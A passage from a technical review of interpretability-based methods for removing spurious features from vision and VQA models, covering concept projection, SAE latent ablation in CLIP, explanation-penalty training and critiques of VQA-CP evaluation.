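2. **Estimate its direction.** Train a linear classifier on images with and without the artefact and take its concept vector, as in the method of Kim and colleagues.
3. **Suppress it.** One version, P-ClArC, projects the direction out whenever the network makes a prediction. Another, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to training images of every class, so that it no longer predicts any of them, and continues training.

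P-ClArC edits the model, while A-ClArC retrains it. Anders and colleagues applied the ClArC framework to coloured digits, ImageNet, photographs of faces, and ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended this work to four medical datasets. They estimate a direction $v$ from a few images that contain the artefact, then score every other image by $v\cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is its activation vector. A person checks the high-scoring images and corrects the labels, and the direction is estimated again from the improved set. This saves a lot of labelling. Concept vectors generally ranked the affected images better than single neurons did. The choice of layer also mattered. Pacemakers in X-rays, for example, could be detected with vectors from late layers but not early ones.

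The study used both artefacts that were already in the data and artefacts that the experimenters inserted:

| Dataset | Already in the data | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| HyperKvasir (digestive tract) | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Pacemakers | Increased brightness |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | None studied | Static noise in one channel |

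An inserted artefact allows a well-controlled test, because the experimenters know exactly which images contain it, but a timestamp is simpler than most differences between hospitals. Real artefacts make a more realistic test, although they come from the same collections the networks were trained on. These experiments can therefore show that a network depends less on an artefact, but not that it will be more accurate at another hospital. If pacemakers are associated with enlarged hearts there too, as they are in CheXpert, ignoring them may even lower accuracy.

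### Zeroing SAE latents

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the layers of CLIP's ViT-B-32 model, with 49,152 latents each. To find latents for a spurious attribute $A$, such as a water background, they split the training images by whether $A$ was present. They then selected every latent whose average activation was higher by at least $\tau$ when it was:

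$$F=\{\,j:\ \mathbb{E}[f_j(x)\mid A]>\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)\mid \text{not }A]+\tau\,\}.$$

They set the selected latents to zero and measured zero-shot accuracy. They chose $\tau$ on validation data using two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised the worst group and allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%.

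Their version of CelebA reverses the roles, so gender is the label and blond hair is the spurious feature. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy over all layers and SAEs.

| Dataset and rule | Unedited | Random latents | Selected neurons | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 78.9% | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
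| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 36.6% |

Latents did better than neurons in every row, but some of the gains are tiny. The worst-group accuracies on CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which fits the 180 blond men in the test set. The strict gain is therefore six more correct images. On Waterbirds, even the best result is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger gains in the study of attention heads came from different CLIP models with better starting points, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

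Ablating random latents hardly changed anything, but this is a weak control. In these SAEs, only 300 to 700 latents are typically active on an image patch, so most randomly chosen latents are already zero. A stricter control would ablate random latents that are active about as often as the selected ones.

The selection used labels for the spurious attribute, so nobody had to interpret a latent first. Joseph and colleagues looked at the images that most activated the selected latents, and these images did show blond hair or land and water backgrounds. The experiment therefore tests whether an SAE separates a known attribute from the rest of the image, not whether a reader can pick out the spurious latents.

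They also tested the method against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because the word "tiger" appears on it. To find the latents for text, they compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with copies that had words added. Zeroing 495 latents in the last layer raised accuracy on three test sets from other research groups, from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. This is the paper's best evidence for removal on new data, because they found the latents using artificially altered images and tested the edit on other groups' data.

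By 2026, Waterbirds had become less useful for testing some newer models. The plan in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) was to use it to measure how well SAEs isolate spurious features in DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The test was noisy and uninformative because the models didn't seem to pick up the link between bird and background.

### Classifying with SAE latents

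An SAE can also change accuracy on shifted data when no concept is removed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet to train two linear classifiers, one on a model's ordinary output and one on the SAE latents computed from it. They tested both on ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-A (photographs selected to be difficult) and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the latents.

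| Model | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation, but accuracy rose in only five of the 12 shifted tests. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the ordinary classifiers.

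These results provide little evidence about removing spurious features. A classifier trained on SAE latents can give a large weight to a "lake" latent, just as an ordinary network can rely on the lake. Testing removal would require identifying that latent, setting it to zero, and comparing the classifier before and after the edit. Both versions should use the SAE, since the table shows that switching to SAE latents can change accuracy by several points in either direction.

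The large loss on renditions may occur because the SAEs, which were trained on ImageNet, don't represent paintings and cartoons well. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which amplifies latents in CLIP instead of removing them, warns that this kind of steering can reduce accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the new data poorly, so it turns the steering off in those cases. Removing latents could have the same problem, because a latent that represents "lake" in photographs may not respond to a lake in a drawing.

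### When the direction also contains the core feature

The main objection to removing a concept from a network's activations is that the removed direction may also encode other features. As explained in the first section, Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe trained on correlated data can partly rely on the core feature even when the core and spurious features have perpendicular directions. In a real network, the two directions may also overlap.

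A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let $c$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $s$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network represents the bird along $u=(1,0)$ and the background along $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so its activation is

$$h=c\,u+s\,w.$$

The classifier predicts "waterbird" when the first coordinate of $h$ is positive. That coordinate is $c+0.6\,s$, so the background affects the score because $w$ overlaps with $u$. An experimenter who wants to remove the background has to estimate $w$, and could try three methods:

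- **Probe:** Train a linear classifier to separate water from land with the widest possible margin. Its normal is $(0,1)$.
- **Overall difference:** Subtract the average activation of all land images from that of all water images. If half the birds are waterbirds and 95% of birds have a matching background, the result points along $0.9\,u+w=(1.5,\,0.8)$.
- **Difference within a class:** Make the same subtraction using only waterbirds. The bird is then the same on both sides, and the result points exactly along $w$.

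The table shows the classifier's score after projecting out each direction.

| Image | No edit | Probe | Overall difference | Difference within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Landbird on water | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.64 |
| Landbird on land | −1.60 | −1.60 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

The probe separates water from land perfectly, but removing its direction changes nothing because the classifier doesn't use the second coordinate. Removing the overall difference takes out most of the core feature and leaves the score $0.22\,c-0.20\,s$, which is almost zero whenever bird and background match. Random noise in the score with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce accuracy on those images to about 59%. Of the three edits, only removing the difference within a class takes out the background and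 keeps the bird.

Joseph and colleagues' method for selecting latents has a similar weakness. In the Waterbirds training data, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds but less than 2% of those with land backgrounds. A latent for webbed feet would therefore be more active on the water images, and the method could select it as a background latent. This may be one reason the strict rule gained so little on Waterbirds. Typographic attacks don't have this problem, because every photograph appears both with and without the added word.

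The objection applies less to head ablation, because Gandelsman and colleagues interpreted the heads through text and didn't train a probe on Waterbirds. But a head can still encode information about both the bird and the background. In the largest CLIP model, the edit lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%. It may have removed some information about the bird, or only a helpful background cue.

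Kumar and colleagues also tested their argument in experiments, but only on text. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so using it could not help them predict the label, and then applied repeated projection. A good removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. On synthetic text, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of words like "never". Accuracy again fell to chance whenever the concept and label were correlated in the data used for removal.

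Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic test, where concept and label agreed in 80% of the examples, stopping when accuracy began to drop would have left the classifier more dependent on the concept than before the edit. At that point, changing the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

These experiments used many rounds of projection, whereas P-ClArC can remove a single direction, so the danger for image models may be smaller than these results suggest. The check would still be useful for any edit in this section. The three models that seemed to ignore the background in Waterbirds would be good candidates, because a background edit that lowers their accuracy has probably removed something else.

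### Better directions and selective edits

One of the two main replies to the objection is to estimate the direction better. Pahde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that linear classifiers can give inaccurate concept directions, because they are trained to separate two sets of images rather than to find the direction in which the concept changes the activations. They describe Pattern-CAVs, a different way of computing the vector, as a more robust alternative. They still use ordinary classifiers to find images that contain an artefact, a task that does depend on separating images. The probe in the example above would also work well for finding such images, even though it would be useless for removing the concept.

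However, a better formula doesn't remove the correlation from the data. The overall difference in the example fails because most water images contain waterbirds. Comparing images within a class solves this, but requires enough images that break the correlation, and Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Pairs of images that differ only in the artefact are better still. They are easy to make for a timestamp or an added word, but much harder for a subtle difference between two scanners.

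Some methods need only a few cleaned images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses attribution to guide an edit to a ResNet-34 trained on Waterbirds. It reports that the edit, using ten cleaned images, substantially reduced the network's dependence on the background, and it compares the method with others, including group DRO and fine-tuning.

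The second reply is to apply the edit only to inputs that need it. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) accepts that an artefact's direction may overlap with useful features, and applies the projection only under a chosen condition, such as when the artefact is relevant to the prediction. If a skin-lesion image contains no ruler, the network processes it as before. This limits the damage to images with the artefact, but on those images the projection still removes whatever the ruler's direction shares with the lesion's. The method also depends on detecting the artefact correctly. It suits rulers and timestamps, which most images lack. It would help less with Waterbirds, where every image has a background that could mislead the classifier.

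## Does training on approved explanations help on new domains?

Training a model to ignore what people marked as irrelevant can raise its accuracy on shifted data, but the explanations don't always cause the gain. In some experiments with a planted signal, marking the signal as irrelevant removed most of the harm it did. In an experiment with questions about photographs, training a model to focus on random parts of the image helped as much as training it to focus on the parts people found relevant.

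### A penalty for wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the ordinary training loss that discourages a model from responding to marked inputs:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

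The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked input $d$ of example $n$ (a pixel, say) as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the predictions change when that input changes slightly, so this term penalises sensitivity only to the marked inputs. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

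For a linear classifier with two classes, the second term has a simple form. If $w_d$ is the weight on input $d$ and $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, the derivative is $(1-2p)\,w_d$, and each marked input costs

$$\lambda_1(1-2p)^2\,w_d^2.$$

The penalty grows with the weight on the marked input and with the model's confidence. In the earlier bird example, the classifier had a weight of 1.39 on the bill and 2.94 on the background. If the bill's weight stays at 1.39, a penalty on the background only has to bring the background's weight below 1.39 for the classifier to follow the bill. Penalised training can therefore raise accuracy on a new domain even if the model still uses the spurious feature a little.

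Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients for inputs that people had marked as irrelevant, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant inputs should be. They used a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs because people's marks can be imprecise.

However, a model can rely on an input even when its gradient with respect to that input is small. Suppose a network codes the background $s$ as −1 for land and 1 for water, and adds $10\tanh(10s)$ to its score. This term is about −10 for land and 10 for water, which is enough to decide most cases. But its slope at both values is less than one millionth, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, and so can fail to show what matters to a prediction.

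The weight $\lambda_1$ sets the trade-off between fitting the labels and respecting the marks. Researchers usually choose such a weight by accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same misleading signal, this favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value made the labels negligible, and the model did no better than guessing. Their rule needs no data from the new domain, so it avoids the selection problem of methods tuned on the test domain.

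If every input is marked, the penalty in the loss makes the model less sensitive to all of them. Ross and colleagues cite work from 1992 in which this alone improved generalisation. A gain after training with a particular set of marks may therefore come from the penalty itself, regardless of which inputs are marked.

### Results with planted signals

Ross and colleagues' main image test was Decoy MNIST. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 55% on the decoy test set, although its training accuracy was 99.6%. When they marked the square in every training image and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the ordinary dataset.

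They got a similar result with a table of 100 examples, each combining four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour. Both sets of measurements predicted the label. The network's accuracy averaged 92% but dropped to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on the four flower columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

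These two tests compared correct marks only with no marks. A third experiment gives better evidence that what people mark matters. It used images of 25 coloured pixels, which the model could classify by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether the three middle pixels in the top row all differed. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

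They also varied the marks when data were scarce. With everything except the corners marked, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. With only the corners marked, accuracy was lower than without marks until there was enough data to learn the harder rule. These opposite effects suggest that the penalty did more than make the network less sensitive in general. However, few real tasks have two perfect rules that depend on separate pixels.

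Ross and colleagues also tried a variant that doesn't need a person to mark inputs by hand. They trained a network normally, selected the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained a new network with a penalty on its gradients for those inputs. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the lost accuracy, but on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable. The variant produces several models that rely on different features, and someone still has to choose between them.

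Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, got much weaker results from the same penalty. They used small sets of images: simple drawings of foxes and cats that differ in head shape, triangles pointing up or down, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. They marked the part of each image that should decide the label. To create a misleading signal, they added a square whose position or colour indicated the class, and they tested on images without it.

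Tao and Shokri's method alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary training step on the labels. In the second, they blank out everything in the image except the marked region, compare the network's internal features for the full and blanked images, and adjust one extra layer to make the full image's features more like the blanked one's. They separate the steps because, in a joint loss, the labels and the explanations can push the weights in opposite directions and cancel out.

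| Training data with a planted square | Labels only | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 100 images | 57.0% | 60.1% | 72.7% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 images | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles, 100 images | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Birds, 60 images | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The penalty beat training on labels alone in three of the eight combinations of dataset and size, by at most 3.5 points. The results may differ from those on Decoy MNIST partly because Ross and colleagues marked the misleading square itself, whereas when the mark is on a beak, the penalty has to suppress everything else in the picture. Tao and Shokri's training sets were also very small.

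In another test, Tao and Shokri trained networks on 100 foxes and cats without planted squares, then showed them only the heads, so the rule stayed the same but the images looked different. The two-step method scored 81.3%, against 62.3% for labels only and 60.6% for the penalty, which suggests that it taught the networks to use the head. But all these shifts are constructed, and Tao and Shokri did not repeat the training with marks in the wrong places. They also point out that removing a known spurious feature from the training data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it.

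### eX2L: pushing two heat maps apart

In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) train two networks side by side on the same images, without needing anyone to mark pixels. One predicts the label, such as the breed of a dog, and the other predicts the confounder, such as the background. They penalise the label network when it uses the same parts of the image as the confounder network.

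To find out which parts a network uses, they compute a heat map with Grad-CAM, a method for image networks. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of activation maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern at every position. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much it affects the score $t$ of the class in question and adds them up:

$$H=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1P\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial t}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

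where $P$ is the number of positions and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{confounder}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(H_{\text{label}},H_{\text{confounder}}),$$

where $S$ measures how similar the two heat maps are. The person's judgement enters through the choice of confounder, which needs a label on every training image.

Medina and colleagues screened 11 similarity measures in preliminary runs and chose five for the full tests. Their most striking results come from the hard version of Spawrious with two backgrounds per breed. The comparison methods include group DRO and DANN, which trains features so that a second network can't use them to tell which domain an input came from. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs.

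| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 2.4% | 54.9 ± 2.5% |
| DANN | 76.8 ± 4.8% | 55.4 ± 9.3% |
| Group DRO | 77.7 ± 2.2% | 54.4 ± 1.4% |
| eX2L, mean absolute difference | 82.2 ± 3.9% | 66.3 ± 8.7% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 81.4 ± 7.5% | 64.3 ± 13.3% |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 76.1 ± 4.5% | 54.1 ± 7.8% |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 74.2 ± 6.6% | 46.1 ± 11.9% |
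| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 60.8 ± 24.1% | 38.0 ± 36.1% |

The best of eX2L's five versions beats DANN, the strongest rival on worst-group accuracy, by 10.9 points. Each method was run only three times and the results varied widely, so the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, and chance could explain much of it. Picking the best version after the test also makes the lead look larger than it would be on fresh data. Three of the five versions did worse than ERM.

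The lead was smaller or absent elsewhere. On the easy version of Spawrious with one usual background per breed, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% and the best eX2L version reached 88.1%. On CelebA they tied at 84.1%. When Medina and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 network with the larger ConvNeXt-Base, eX2L's lead over group DRO in worst-group accuracy on hard Spawrious shrank to 2.8 points (50.4% against 47.7%). eX2L's worst-group accuracy was 16 points lower than with ResNet-50, although they present the result as evidence that the method benefits from stronger networks.

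Part of eX2L's advantage over ERM comes from how it samples training examples. It samples every combination of label and confounder equally often, whereas the ERM baseline follows the skewed proportions in the data. In preliminary runs on Waterbirds, the version based on absolute differences reached a worst-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with equal sampling and 53.4% without it. On hard Spawrious, group DRO also used equal sampling and did no better than ERM, so the heat maps may have contributed more there. A run with equal sampling and no similarity penalty would have settled this, but Medina and colleagues didn't include one. They also didn't test whether pushing the label network away from a random heat map works equally well.

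Researchers have also tried this kind of training on problems other than planted signals. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf fine-tuned vision transformers with foreground masks and tested them on shifted versions of ImageNet. Bassi and colleagues (2024) worked on background bias in chest X-rays, with test data from outside sources, and Joshi and colleagues (2022) developed *ER-Test* to evaluate such training on text. These tests are closer to real use than a grey square planted in a corner. But a gain on new data can still come from adding any penalty, even one based on wrong explanations, and repeating the training with wrong explanations would test for this.

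### Do wrong explanations work as well?

The most thorough test of this kind uses visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a long list. Models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question alone, so the wording is the spurious feature. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is yes. The VQA-CP dataset reveals this reliance on wording by changing the usual answers to each kind of question between training and test.

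Two methods tried to correct the habit by making models pay attention to the right part of the photograph. Both measure the sensitivity of an answer $a$ to an image region $v_i$ by adding up the entries of the gradient,

$$S(a,v_i)=\big(\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid\text{image, question})\big)^{\top}\mathbf 1.$$

HINT penalises the model if it ranks image regions differently from people. Researchers had recorded people's attention for about 9% of the questions. SCR, which can also use written explanations, penalises the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Each method raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

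In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) asked whether the human explanations were responsible. They trained the same model with three kinds of wrong explanation. The first reversed the importance scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. The second gave every region a random score, and the third used new random scores in every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. VQA v2 is the original dataset, where the usual answers are similar in training and test.

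| Explanations used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random regions, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CP, the source of the explanations changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the versions trained on different explanations, but each version differed clearly from the model without explanations. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. For HINT, the version trained on relevant regions matched the other three on 90–92% of questions and the original model on 84%.

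Shrestha and colleagues think the training works because it weakens what the model has learned about typical answers. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. The same weakening hurt performance on VQA v2, where the typical answers still hold.

To test this idea, they used a penalty with no explanations at all. It pushes the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

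$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(P,\,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P,\,\mathbf 0).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the mismatch between the model's answer scores $P$ and a target. The target is the true answer $y$ in the first term and zero for every answer in the second. Applying the second term as a penalty on a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, about the same as the methods that use human explanations.

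The breakdown by type of question gives a more detailed picture. These are the VQA-CP results for SCR:

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| Relevant regions | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| Irrelevant regions | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| Random regions, fixed | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Zero-score penalty, 1% of questions | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

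Almost all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. The more common answer is "no" in the training data and "yes" in the test data, so a model that outputs "no" less often scores higher without using the picture. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on the picture, hardly improved.

Training on relevant regions beat training on random regions by 2.9 points on the remaining questions, where guessing is hardest. Random regions led by 4.4 points on yes/no questions, so the overall averages hide both differences. The advantage on the remaining questions is some evidence that the content of the explanations matters. But on those questions, the model trained on relevant regions was only 0.8 points better than the model without explanations, and the zero-score penalty did almost as well. For HINT, the lead over random regions was just 0.6 points.

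Training on human explanations also slightly changed which regions the models were most sensitive to. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers for which a model's most sensitive region wasn't among the three most relevant ones. This share was lowest for the versions trained on relevant regions, but it was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

### A test set that rewards guessing

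It may be especially easy to improve on VQA-CP for the wrong reason, because the shift between its training and test sets is predictable, as Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020). The dataset's creators sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned whole groups to training or test. Answers that are common in training therefore tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

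A program can exploit this without any image or language model. Suppose that for one type of question, 90% of the training answers are no and 10% are yes. Drawing answers in proportion to the inverse of these frequencies gives yes 90% of the time. If the test frequencies are also reversed, the program's accuracy is

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%.$$

Teney and colleagues ran this kind of program on the real dataset and also tested two simple changes to a trained model. One removes the model's top answer and takes the next. The other pairs each question with a random image and trains the model to give the correct answer a low score for that pair. The last column shows overall accuracy on 8,000 questions they held out from the training data.

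| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Top answer removed | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random images, strong penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| Random images, weaker penalty | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |

No published method in the comparison scored above 72.8% on yes/no questions or 31.1% on number questions, so random answers did better than all of them on both. The last column shows the accuracy lost on familiar data. Most researchers missed this loss because they retrained their models on VQA v2 before measuring accuracy on familiar data. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that reverses the usual answers lowers accuracy less there.

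VQA-CP also had no official validation set, and many researchers chose their settings and stopping points on the test set. This is worse than the selection problem in DomainBed because the shift is reversed, so the setting that does best on the test data may just be the one that weakens the usual answers most. Teney and colleagues recommend reporting the same model's accuracy on held-out training questions and focusing on the "other" questions. The weaker random-image penalty raised accuracy on the "other" questions by two points, with a moderate loss on held-out questions, and they think this may be a real improvement.

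Shrestha and colleagues noticed another problem that affects HINT and SCR. The human annotations cover only part of the training data, and the answers in that part are distributed more like those in the test set. A model that receives extra training on these questions may learn something about the test answers, whatever regions it focuses on. Nobody had measured this effect. It could also have helped the random versions of HINT and SCR, since they used the same questions. But a model trained with the zero-score penalty on the entire training set reached 48.2%, so a gain of this size doesn't depend on the skewed subset.

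Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan co-wrote both of these critical papers, so the papers aren't independent. However, the result from inverted random answers is easy to check.

### Does a better heat map mean better generalisation?

If correct explanations caused the gains, the models whose attribution maps matched the experts' marks most closely should also do best on shifted data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with several methods that train networks to ignore everything outside an expert's mask. They included the penalty of Ross and colleagues and a method of their own, ActDiff. For each training image $x$, ActDiff makes a copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and adds

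$$\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $o$ is the activation in a late layer. The network has to produce similar activations for both versions, so anything outside the mask should stop mattering.

Viviano and colleagues score an attribution map by keeping only its brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains. They then divide the number of kept pixels that are in the mask by the number of pixels that are in the mask, the kept set or both. If the mask and the kept set have 100 pixels each and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

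The first experiment used artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two. In training, the position of a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer, and this position was reversed in the test. Ordinary training produced a network that followed the box and ranked the test images in exactly the wrong order. ActDiff corrected this. The penalty of Ross and colleagues stopped the network from relying on the box but made training unstable, and it never reached the best performance. On these images, networks with better saliency maps also generalised better.

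One comparison from the same experiment doesn't fit that pattern. Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, so it could not learn from the box. It did well on the test images, but its attribution maps still highlighted the box. Someone reading those maps would have wrongly concluded that the network needed correcting.

They then built two tasks from public medical images. In one, the disease was correlated with the hospital the images came from, and in the other with the angle of view. They changed these correlations between training and test. Training with masks improved accuracy under the shift, but how well a network's maps matched the experts' masks was not strongly related to how well it generalised.

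Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may not always come from a particular part of the image. This is plausible for both tasks, because a different angle changes the whole image, including the organ inside the mask, and a different scanner can too. Training with a mask can teach a network where to look, but not which properties of that region to ignore. Medina and colleagues met the same difficulty on CelebA, where the network has to predict hair colour, but the hair and the signs of gender occupy much of the same area. Their strictest measure, which penalises every shared pixel, did worse there than the more tolerant cosine similarity.

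The medical results are weaker evidence against training on explanations than the VQA results. A poor match between maps and accuracy could mean that the masks didn't matter or that the maps don't reliably show what a network uses. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps were unreliable in this way when they planted hospital tags in X-rays. Only training with wrong masks would distinguish between the two possibilities.

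### What defenders can answer

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that tests of these methods have been unfair because the models often lacked the information they were supposed to use. VQA models of this type receive a list of features describing regions of the photograph instead of the photograph itself, and these descriptions are often wrong or incomplete. If a region's features don't show that it contains a red umbrella, training a model to focus on that region won't help it answer a question about the umbrella's colour. Reich and Schultz report that the methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this.

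Their argument explains why relevant regions might have failed to beat random ones. But the original gains still aren't evidence for the explanations, because random regions produced gains of the same size. A stronger case would require repeating the random controls with corrected inputs to see whether relevant regions then produce larger gains than random ones.

VQA-CP may also be an unusual test of marking what is irrelevant. HINT and SCR mark the relevant part of the photograph, but the spurious signal is in the question, and the explanations don't mark the question's wording as misleading. In Decoy MNIST, by contrast, the marks cover the misleading signal, and random marks would usually miss it. The failure of HINT and SCR may therefore be weak evidence about cases where a person has correctly identified the spurious feature, which are also the cases that interpretable feature edits are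 meant for.

That answer is reasonable, but most of the positive studies haven't tested it. Ross and colleagues compared different marks only on the 25-pixel images, where the choice clearly mattered. Tao and Shokri varied the parts of their method but not whether the marks were correct, and Medina and colleagues varied the similarity measure and the sampling. The study of CLIP's attention heads in the previous section did include a random control, which reproduced part of the largest gain. Penalised training can change every weight in a network, so it has even more ways to improve accuracy that are unrelated to the explanation.

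A fair control for training with masks would use the same images, the same total marked area and the same effort in choosing the penalty weight, and change only which areas are marked. Shuffling the masks between images is the easiest way to do this, but it fails when the spurious feature always appears in the same place. If a hospital tag is always in the top left corner, a shuffled mask still covers it, and the control model will improve as much as the one trained with the real masks. The experimenter then has to move the masks to other parts of the image.

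## Can ablating sparse autoencoder features correct a biased text classifier?

Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can correct a biased text classifier, at least on the most widely used task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. After they ablated the features they judged irrelevant and retrained the last layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as an oracle on balanced data. But deleting words such as "she" from the biographies works about as well, so the result doesn't show that this task needs an SAE.

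### Male professors and female nurses

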